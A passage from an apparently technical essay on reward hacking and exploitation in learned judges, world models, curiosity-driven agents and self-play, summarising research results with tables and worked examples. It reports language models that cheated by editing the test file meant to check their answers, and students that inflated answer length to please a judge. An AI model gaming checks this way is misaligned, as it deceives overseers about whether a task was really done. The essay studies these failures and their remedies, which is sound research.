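The experiment is good evidence that a judge can stay useful for longer if it keeps learning. It doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the judges also differed in their earlier training, with one learning from a fixed student and the other from a changing one. A cleaner test would copy the judge partway through a live run, freeze the copy, and continue training the same student against each version.

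The live judge may still have had errors to exploit, despite the stability. Ye and colleagues identified reward hacking mainly by excessive length, so they could have missed a subtler kind. Their live-trained students also became wordier. On the main test set, the largest one averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher. They also chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its replies were an acceptable length, so the published scores don't come from the live judge's influence alone.

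The live judge, or discriminator, also had to be well matched to the student. With the 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary copying. With the 3-billion-parameter student, using a discriminator larger than the student lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### A judge that waits for the policy

A judge can also alternate between being frozen and being live. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play chords along with a melody without seeing the notes to come. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. When trained on those rewards alone, the model learned to repeat a few safe chords.

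The researchers added a discriminator that saw only the chords and estimated the probability D that they came from real music. The policy received an extra reward of −log(1 − D). After a warm-up, the discriminator was updated only when this reward had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a constant D of about 63%. It therefore stayed frozen until the policy's chords could fool it. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated 67 times, including 40 during the warm-up.

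In this table, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity measures how many distinct chord patterns the model produces.

| Source of the chords | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to copy real music | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
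| Real music | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The gain in diversity held up over three repetitions of the training. Twelve experienced musicians played with the system and rated it higher than an earlier one for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. The earlier system had used less varied training data and lacked a bonus for varied output, so those ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect. The study also compares training with a discriminator to training without one, so it doesn't show whether a discriminator frozen after the warm-up would have done as well.

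The discriminator did not prevent every kind of exploitation. The full system also had fixed rules against silence, repetition and malformed output. When Wu and colleagues removed these rules, the policy learned to produce invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still learning. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456.

### A judge that remembers old output

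A judge that keeps training only on the policy's latest output may forget older faults, and the policy could then return to them. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used replay buffers to reduce this cycling and forgetting. Half of the generated examples in each discriminator batch came from the policy's most recent output, and half from a random sample of all its output so far. Both buffers held only answers that had passed an automatic check. The discriminator also stopped learning whenever its accuracy on the latest output reached 80%.

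The policy's reward was the result of the check, 1 or 0, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A program that passed its tests received a reward of 0.2 if that estimate was 0.2, and a program that failed received 0. In most tasks, the demonstrations came from people.

To test for reward hacking, Damani and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned a solution and the file that tested it. The model was supposed to leave the test file alone but could earn the reward by changing it. Another AI model had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this cheat. Models trained only on the automatic check cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved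 rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model.

The 1% cheating rate is lower than theory predicts for an ideal discriminator, which scores an answer by how common it is in the demonstrations relative to the policy's output. If the policy cheated 1% of the time, a cheating answer would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, and an honest one only about 0.48. Cheating should therefore become more common until it reached at least the 10% in the demonstrations. Perhaps the buffer of old output kept the earlier burst of cheating in the discriminator's training, or perhaps the policy's cheats looked different from those in the demonstrations. The main comparisons don't remove the buffers, so they can't settle this.

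Live training brought back some of the instability of GANs. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. This resembles the Dirac-GAN, with length in place of the generator's parameter. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustments reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

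### Judging the answer instead of its source

All these discriminators learn to separate demonstrations from the policy's output, so training can lower a good answer's score just because the policy wrote it. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a judge trained on answers labeled by their source learns to recognize style instead of good reasoning. They still trained the judge alongside the policy but changed the labels, so that the positive examples include policy solutions whose final answer matches the expert's and the negative examples include expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors.

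This makes the objectives divergent again. If every answer from the policy matched the expert's, all its solutions would count as positive, and the judge would not be trained to mark any of them down. With the best setting for each combination of model and task, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations in seven of nine. On grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with the method, against 70.1% after fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues note that a matching answer is only weak evidence of good reasoning, since a solution can contain errors and still end with the right answer. A policy could therefore still exploit this judge with such solutions.

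## Policies that exploit errors in a learned world model

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, such as the next camera image and whether a robot has dropped its load, whereas a critic predicts only how much reward will follow. A policy can train inside the world model instead of in the real environment, which helps because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to damage. But the policy can also learn behavior that succeeds only because of the model's mistakes.

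### Practising on predictions

Engineers usually first record what happens when an existing policy acts in the real environment. They train the world model to predict each recorded state from the previous state and action, then freeze it. The policy being trained then chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again from the predicted state, repeating to form a chain of predictions called a rollout. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward over many rollouts.

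As with an actor and a critic, the policy and the world model have different objectives but not opposed ones. The policy still moves toward whatever the model overrates. Training in the real environment eliminates a trick that doesn't work because it earns no reward, but inside the model the same trick keeps earning predicted reward.

The model is most accurate near the recorded data, and a policy tends to leave that region as it improves. Errors also accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 90% of ten-step rollouts are free of serious errors, compared with about 37% of hundred-step rollouts.

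### Monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early and clear demonstration of a policy exploiting errors in a learned world model in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts exceeds 750.

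The training data were 10,000 recorded attempts at the game by an agent acting at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary search adjusted them so that the policy survived as long as possible inside the world model, and the policy never played the real game during this training.

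In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy had access to the world model's internal state, as if a player could see the game's memory, and that this made such tricks easier to find.

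Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the world model more random. At every step, the model assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes, and the program draws one of them. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the program draw unlikely outcomes more often. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely one. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then tested each policy in the real game.

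| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

The gap at 0.10 is mostly a plain failure of the model, although it looks like the most extreme exploitation. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, the monsters at this temperature never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model never switched to the outcome in which a fireball appears. The paper calls this mode collapse, although no discriminator was involved. Almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100, so the policy had nothing to learn and no error to seek out. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence of exploitation,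 because they depended on how the agent moved.

Randomness helped because it brought the fireballs back and made tricks unreliable. A sequence of moves that depends on one exact chain of predictions fails when the chain varies. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder to survive in than the real game, so the policy scored better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the fireballs moved so erratically that the policy learned less, though its real scores also varied less from one attempt to the next. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

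### Ranking two policies the wrong way round

Eight years later, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defined the problem. The paper credits Ha and Schmidhuber's work with helping to establish the phrase "model exploitation", but traces similar uses of the word to 1996. Its definition compares the real environment's transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, with the learned approximation. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A earns more than B in the real environment but less than B in the learned model.

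The definition depends on how the world model ranks policies rather than on the size of its errors. A world model that overrated every policy by 10 points would be harmless, because the best policy would still rank first.

A proof in the paper includes a two-state example that can be illustrated with a walking robot. The robot earns 1 point for each step it is upright and nothing after it falls, because it can't get up. In reality, its steady gait never leads to a fall, while its hasty gait leads to one with probability 0.1 at each step. The learned model swaps these probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that never falls has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and one that risks a fall at each step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Training inside the model therefore selects the hasty gait, which has a predicted value of 10 but a real value of about 5.3, even though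 none of the model's predicted probabilities is off by more than 0.1.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every slight variation of it, such as the set of all policies. On such a set, a learned model is safe from exploitation only if it ranks every pair of policies as the real environment does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value.

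The proof compares the slopes of the real and predicted values with respect to the policy's action probabilities. Suppose two of these probabilities can change, and raising them increases the real value at rates of 1 and 0 and the predicted value at rates of 1 and 1. Lowering the first probability by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.02 then reduces the real value by 0.01 and increases the predicted value by 0.01, so the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. Such a change exists wherever the two sets of slopes don't point in the same direction. The paper shows that if they point in the same direction throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically.

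The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best possible value, or to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

### The link to reward hacking

Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way in 2022, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. They proved that hacking is unavoidable on the same kind of policy set. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards, so that doubling every reward doubles the value. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a different argument, which covers both reward functions and transition models.

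For any exploitable pair of transition models, one can construct a pair of reward functions that is hackable with the same two policies, but the converse does not always hold. If one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one, they rank a policy that always presses red and a policy that always presses blue in opposite orders. But both scores depend only on which button is pressed, so no error in a transition model's prediction of what happens next could reverse either ranking.

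Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, some imperfect reward function is nearly always safe from exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that their conditions do not guarantee the same for transition models. In the paper's counterexample, though, exploitation is impossible because every transition model ranks the three listed policies in the same order. It is still not known what makes a finite list safe in general.

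### How far ahead a policy can safely look

Under the theorem, a reversal of any size counts, even one too small to matter. The theorem also shows only that a misleading pair of policies exists, not that training will find it. The paper therefore adds a weaker notion, in which a pair of transition models is ε-exploitable if the models rank two policies in opposite orders and the gap between the policies exceeds ε in both models.

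This version can be avoided if the policy doesn't look too far ahead. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any outcome, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

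For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

This bound is the tightest possible using δ alone, because the example with two gaits reaches it exactly. The bound can still be very loose for a particular model. In one example with three states, δ was 0.81 and the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. The bound is also hard to apply to a large neural network, because δ is set by the worst prediction. A model is likely to be badly wrong about some state it was never trained on, and as δ approaches 1, the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε.

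### Missed grasps and imagined success

Exploitation is still a practical problem in 2026. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner called RP1, a network that starts with a plan of no movement and revises it eight times. After each revision, a frozen world model predicts where the plan leads and a critic estimates how far that is from the goal. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a target, using only camera images. Sommer and Schilling inspected the failures and found that one of their two world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search could not have fixed this, because the model already predicted that the plan would work.

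Sommer and Schilling instead corrected the world model. They ran the trained planner in the simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results equally with the original recordings, trained the world model further on the mixture and then retrained the planner. Because the cube already counted as being in place in 56% of tests, they report a hard score, on which 0 means no better than leaving the arm still. For the model with the missed grasps, the hard score rose from 83.4% to 88.6%, and predictions of that kind became much less common. A second round didn't help this model. For the other model, the score rose from 66.6% to 84.8% after two rounds. Sommer and Schilling say the correction reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

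Their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of correcting exploited errors from the benefit of having more data. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *WoVR*. Their policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The world model was a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, and a small classifier predicted from the generated frames whether the task had succeeded. They used the hand-built simulator LIBERO as the real environment.

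During training, success in the generated video could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. Jiang and colleagues then retrained the world model on attempts by the improved policy, which brought the two curves closer together. The table gives success in the simulator, averaged over two groups of ten tasks.

| Attempts used to train the world model | Success after training the policy |
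|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

Adding a thousand more attempts of the old kind raised success by 1.7 percentage points, while adding a thousand by the improved policy raised it by 6.7. The source of the data therefore mattered more than the amount, as one would expect if the improved policy had reached states that the old recordings didn't cover. The table also shows that a flawed world model can be very useful, since even the uncorrected one raised success by more than 25 points.

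Retraining on the policy's own data requires the real-world trials that the world model was meant to replace, including failures, which may be dangerous. The policy also changes again after each round, so it may find new errors in the world model. Retraining can still be worthwhile. Over four groups of tasks, Jiang and colleagues spent 2,500 attempts per group on training the policy directly in the simulator, which raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. Their own method reached 69.5% with the same number of attempts.

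### Shorter rollouts

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to accumulate. Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts partway through a task, near the point where the starting policy usually failed, so that the model didn't have to predict the earlier steps. Without this change, average success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. The method needs recorded images from the middle of each task and someone to choose the starting point.

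*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) plans only three steps ahead. It takes five short action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each with a single gradient step through the world model to raise its predicted score. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. On 24 simulated control tasks, this planning could significantly outperform the policy alone. The adjustments were therefore often real improvements, and optimizing against a learned model doesn't always lead to serious exploitation.

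Several features may explain this success. The program uses a short horizon and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It also evaluates the world model only 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for a standard planner that tries random variations, so it has fewer chances to come across an error.

A short rollout leaves out later consequences, so a critic has to estimate the reward beyond the last step. A planner can exploit the critic's overestimates too.

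### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

To find out where a model is unreliable, engineers often train an ensemble of several networks with the same task but different random starting parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and spread out where data are thin. Each extra network adds computation to training. The networks can also agree and still be wrong, because networks trained on the same recordings can share the same mistake.

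The program can subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward. Suppose it is comparing three plans:

| Plan | Predicted value | Disagreement | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits an error | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| New but sound | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Familiar | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |

If the penalty is half the disagreement, the plans score 7.5, 6.5 and 5.75, and the program picks the exploit. If the penalty equals the disagreement, they score 3, 5 and 5.5, and it picks the familiar plan. It picks the plan that is really best only if the penalty is between about 0.67 and 0.8 times the disagreement. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) makes the general point that this kind of pessimism gives up exploration and generalization, which are much of the reason for having a world model.

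Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, had the same problem with robot policies. They trained a separate network, rather than an ensemble, to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame clip of generated video was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They multiplied the reward by 1 − αh, where h is this score and α sets the strength of the penalty. For example, with α = 0.3 and h = 0.5, a reward of 1 becomes 0.85. Setting α to 0.3 worked best on two groups of LIBERO tasks, but α = 1 worked better on the third, where the video drifted further from reality. Too strong a penalty discards experience that is useful despite its visual flaws.

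Average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR without retraining reached 60.9% in the same tests and did better on one of the three groups. On a real robot, Chen and colleagues recorded 32 successes in 40 trials, against 29 for WoVR, a difference that could easily be chance. Their score measures how closely generated video matches real video in appearance, depth and motion, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee physical correctness. A clean-looking clip of a cube attaching itself to a gripper might still score well, and because the score comes from another learned model, the policy could learn to exploit that too.

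### Asking which prediction looks real

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the world model without new trials. Although most people can't demonstrate how to control a robot, anyone can see that an object has passed through a wall. They show a person two imagined rollouts and ask which is more physically realistic, then train the world model to make the chosen rollout more probable relative to the other. The wording of the question matters because a person asked which rollout did better might choose an unrealistic one. For example, they might prefer a rollout that reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by going through a wall to one that takes seven steps around it, and training would then reinforce the error.

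Each comparison provides little information. In small puzzle games, the method needed about a million comparisons to roughly match the accuracy gained from 1,000 recorded transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues reduced the number needed by choosing rollouts that began where an ensemble's predictions differed most. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 random ones raised it to 93.2%. A program with access to the true rules supplied the answers, so the results don't show how well people would do. The maze experiment also measured the model's errors and uncertainty, not the performance of a policy trained inside the repaired model.

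## Agents rewarded for surprising their own predictor

A curiosity-driven agent acts in the real environment and receives its predictor's errors as reward, so it goes to places the predictor has not yet learned. Engineers use this reward mostly where the environment itself rarely provides one. A policy trained inside a world model also benefits from the model's errors, but its designers did not intend this.

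### Two losses from one error

At each step, the agent in state s takes action a, the predictor f guesses the next state, and the environment moves to the actual next state s′. Let e be the squared distance between the guess f(s, a) and s′. The losses are then

predictor's loss = e, policy's loss = −e

The policy's reward is the prediction error e, which it can raise only by going somewhere else. The predictor's reward is −e, so it is trained to lower the error, and it can do that only by learning. The two rewards always add up to zero, so the objectives are opposed by construction.

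Schmidhuber's 1990 system rewarded an agent for surprising its own predictor. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) describes this as its authors' first system designed to invent and answer questions. In this reading, the question is what will happen after an action, and the prediction is an attempted answer. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) sets out the intended cycle. The policy seeks out situations where the predictor fails, the predictor learns from them, the reward for visiting them falls, and the policy gets "bored" and moves on.

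The cycle can work well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score, yet they outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the images. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, losing the last life restores the full wall. The predictor already predicts that scene accurately, so the agent got more reward by staying alive. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits games because designers place new things to find on the way to a high score.

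### A lamp and a coin

Suppose pressing a switch always turns on a lamp, and the predictor starts by giving this a probability of 0.5. The agent's reward is the predictor's squared error, which is 0.25 on the first press. If training after each press moves the prediction 20% of the way toward the actual outcome, the reward is multiplied by 0.64 each time. It falls to 0.16 on the second press and about 0.003 on the eleventh. The total reward never exceeds about 0.69, however many times the agent presses the switch.

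If the agent flips a fair coin instead, the best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the squared error can't average less than 0.25. Training makes the prediction slightly worse by pulling it toward the latest flip, and the reward averages about 0.28 per flip however long the agent keeps flipping. On average, three flips give more total reward than the lamp ever will.

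The predictor can eliminate its error on the lamp, so the policy then has to find reward elsewhere, which produces new experience. But the policy can keep collecting reward from the coin indefinitely while the predictor learns nothing. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) gives the example of an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, which is unpredictable but not interesting. The same failure can happen without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that errors will also persist if the predictor is too small, learns badly or can't see everything relevant.

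### Is a GAN a curious agent?

In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, Schmidhuber treats each image as an action, for which the environment returns 1 if the image belongs to the training set and 0 if not. Let D be the predictor's estimate of the probability of a 1. For a generated image the correct output is 0, so the predictor's logarithmic loss is −log(1 − D). A policy rewarded with that loss learns to lower log(1 − D), which is the generator's original objective. The objection that Goodfellow and colleagues raised in 2014 was about predictability minimization, so it doesn't apply to this claim.

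There is still good reason to treat the two designs as distinct, because their training data differ. A GAN's discriminator trains partly on real images, which the generator did not make, while a curious agent's predictor learns from the results of the agent's own actions. If a discriminator were trained only on those results, all labeled fake, it would soon output 0 ("fake") every time, and the policy would have neither a reward nor anything to imitate.

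Engineers also want different outcomes from the two methods. In an ideal GAN, the generated images match the data and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. A curious agent has no data to match, and its useful products are exploration and a better predictor. The ideal GAN's discriminator can do no better than chance, like the predictor facing the coin, but this is the goal for a GAN and would be a failure for a curious agent. Schmidhuber's claim is convincing about the opposed losses, but the two methods are not interchangeable.

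### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues did not see their agents get stuck on randomness in the games, so they built an environment to provoke it, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never got there with that reward alone, but with curiosity added, it typically learned to get there every time.

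The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent could now produce surprises without exploring.

The effect could have depended on how the program encoded the images. Predicting raw pixels had worked badly even in the games, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error, so Burda and colleagues tested the television with two encodings that had worked well. Random features come from a network whose random parameters never change. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to guess which action the agent took between two successive images. The television drastically slowed learning with both encodings, though some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently given enough time. These agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the television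 that a purely curious agent would not have had.

### Different noise defeats different remedies

Inverse-dynamics features should filter out noise that the agent doesn't influence. Leaves moving in the wind carry no information about the agent's last action, so training doesn't push the features to encode them, and errors in predicting them earn no reward. The filter fails on the television because a change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) identifies noise that depends on the agent's actions as the weakness of this method.

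Random network distillation bases its reward on prediction error for the current observation instead of the next one. A fixed random network turns each observation into a list of numbers, a second network learns to reproduce that list from the same observation, and the reward is the second network's error. Coin flips soon stop producing much reward, because heads and tails are only two observations and the second network learns both. The same would happen with a television that had a few fixed channels. An agent can still get stuck watching white noise, because almost every picture is new.

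Mavor-Parker and colleagues still trained their network to predict the next state, but also to estimate the variance of the outcome. The agent's reward is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of that variance. For the coin, the two terms are both about 0.25 and cancel out. In small grid mazes without a television, this agent explored about as well as an ordinary curious one. When there was a television, only this agent explored much. However, the network needs time to learn which outcomes are noisy, and until then the agent is still rewarded for noise.

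An ensemble avoids estimating the noise. Its members all learn to predict 0.5 for the coin, so a reward for their disagreement disappears.

### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber recognized the problem by 1991 and proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. In his system, a "confidence" network learned how large the predictor's error usually was in each situation, and the policy earned reward when this estimate fell. The test environment had 100 states and reacted partly at random. The error on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration.

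The agent's reward depends heavily on how the program measures improvement. A simple method is to compute the error on one outcome, train on that outcome, and compute the error on it again. In the coin example, the training step moves the prediction 20% closer to the latest flip, so the error on that flip always falls by 36%. The agent receives a reward of about 0.1 per flip forever, although the predictor gets no better at guessing the next flip. The lamp gives a reward of 0.09 on the first press and less each time after that, so the agent still gets more reward from the coin.

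*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) avoids this mistake with learning-progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns to estimate the first network's typical error before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the updated network's error on an observation it has not yet trained on, with both on a logarithmic scale. The reward averages zero for a coin, because the two errors are equal on average, and is positive for a lamp until the network has learned the answer.

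Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings. The table gives the share of 100 regions, defined by position and speed, that the agent visited.

| Basis of the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
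| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning-progress monitoring, but two of the alternatives explored more without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between runs. In a larger three-dimensional maze, learning-progress monitoring visited the most positions in both noisy versions, but a method that rewards distance from earlier states visited very slightly more in the version without noise.

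### A grid that is half noise

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) takes the predictor's current error and subtracts an estimate of the error that training can't remove. A small network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors that remain after each training step. It predicts how hard an observation is to learn, unlike the critic in an actor-critic pair, which predicts future reward.

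Bhaskara and Wang's test used a 30-by-30 grid of cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always showed the same pattern. In the right half, each visit produced a new random pattern. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between the guess and a random pattern is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. Training cannot lower this noise floor. The agent started at the boundary, on the noisy side, and took 35,000 steps. They then measured the predictor's average error on the predictable half, where it could in principle reach zero.

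| Basis of the reward | Error on the predictable half | Late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Rarity of visits to the cell | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Drop in error after one training step | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
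| Error minus critic's estimate, one stored value per cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Error minus critic's estimate, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

An agent rewarded for prediction error did no better than one whose predictor answers 0.5 for every pixel. Random network distillation failed when given the noisy pixels but worked fairly well when given the position, which never contained noise. An agent rewarded for the one-step drop in error did worse than one that moved at random, as the coin example would suggest. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this poor result to the randomness of single comparisons and call the method Schmidhuber's. But Schmidhuber's 1991 system measured changes in a learned estimate, so the result does not count directly against it.

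The critic's estimates average over many visits, and the neural network also shares what it learns between cells. The estimates still don't fully remove the bias, because they come from errors measured after training on the same pattern. In the coin example, the critic would settle near 0.18 instead of 0.28. In the grid the bias was small, and within 400 steps the estimate for noisy cells was within 5% of the true floor.

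Rewarding rare visits gave a much larger error than random movement, even though the agent spent more of its late training among learnable cells, so time spent in the learnable half doesn't explain all the results. Random movement also did unusually well here because the grid had no walls and the learnable half was next to the starting point. Bhaskara and Wang did not test larger environments or compare their method with learning-progress monitoring. Both methods may neglect something learnable if progress on it is so slow that it looks like noise.

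The version that subtracts the true noise floor is the cleanest comparison with the original design, because it keeps the same predictor and loss and changes only the policy's reward. If training lowers the predictor's error on a learnable pattern by 0.1, the policy's reward for that pattern still falls by 0.1, and it reaches zero once the predictor has mastered the pattern. Yet the agent spent nearly all its late training where there was something to learn. The trap therefore came from rewarding errors that no training could remove, not from the opposition between the two components. Their objectives are now divergent instead of exactly opposed, because moving from a noisy cell to a half-learned one raises the policy's reward and lowers the predictor's error.

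## Self-play in games: cycles, forgetting and exploitable champions

An agent in self-play trains against copies of itself, so it always has opponents at its own level. If it played only much weaker opponents, it would win nearly every game whatever it changed, so its loss would have almost no gradient to follow.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that a version trained to beat the previous one will also beat all earlier versions, which is false in some games.

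### Rock-paper-scissors against past opponents

Suppose the first agent always plays rock, and each new version is the best response to the last. The second version plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, yet the fourth is identical to the first. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

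Fictitious play, a method from 1951, responds to the average of all past opponents instead. R, P and S are the number of times rock, paper and scissors have appeared so far. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, rock would score S − P against this history, paper R − S, and scissors P − R. After one rock, paper is best. After one rock and one paper, paper still scores 1, scissors 0 and rock −1, so the next version plays paper again.

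If ties go to the current move, the sequence is one rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks, twelve papers and so on. After the second run, each run is three rounds longer than the last, but the history grows faster than the runs, so each run shifts the averages less. After 901 rounds the shares are 36% rock, 31% paper and 33% scissors. After 8,551 rounds they are 34.2%, 32.5% and 33.3%, and they continue toward one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium.

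The latest version keeps changing, though. At any point it plays a single move, and an opponent who knows that move can win every time. Only the mixture of all the versions is safe from this, so a designer who keeps just the final agent loses that protection.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues showed that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating, and the result between two agents is the difference in their ratings. In a cyclic game, every agent's results against all the others average to zero.

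Suppose A beats B by 3 points on average, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. Averaging each agent's results, with a 0 for playing itself, gives ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. From the ratings alone, A should beat B by 1 and C by 2, and B should beat C by 1. Subtracting these margins from the actual results leaves a pure cycle in which A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 2. A and C draw because C's 2-point advantage in the cycle cancels A's 2-point advantage in the ratings.

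Self-play suits the transitive part of a game, where getting better against one opponent means getting better against all. On the cyclic part, it can cycle through strategies forever. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on two highly non-transitive games, Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields, and a similar game called Lotto. Methods that trained new agents against a mixture of a whole population did much better than self-play.

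### The spinning top

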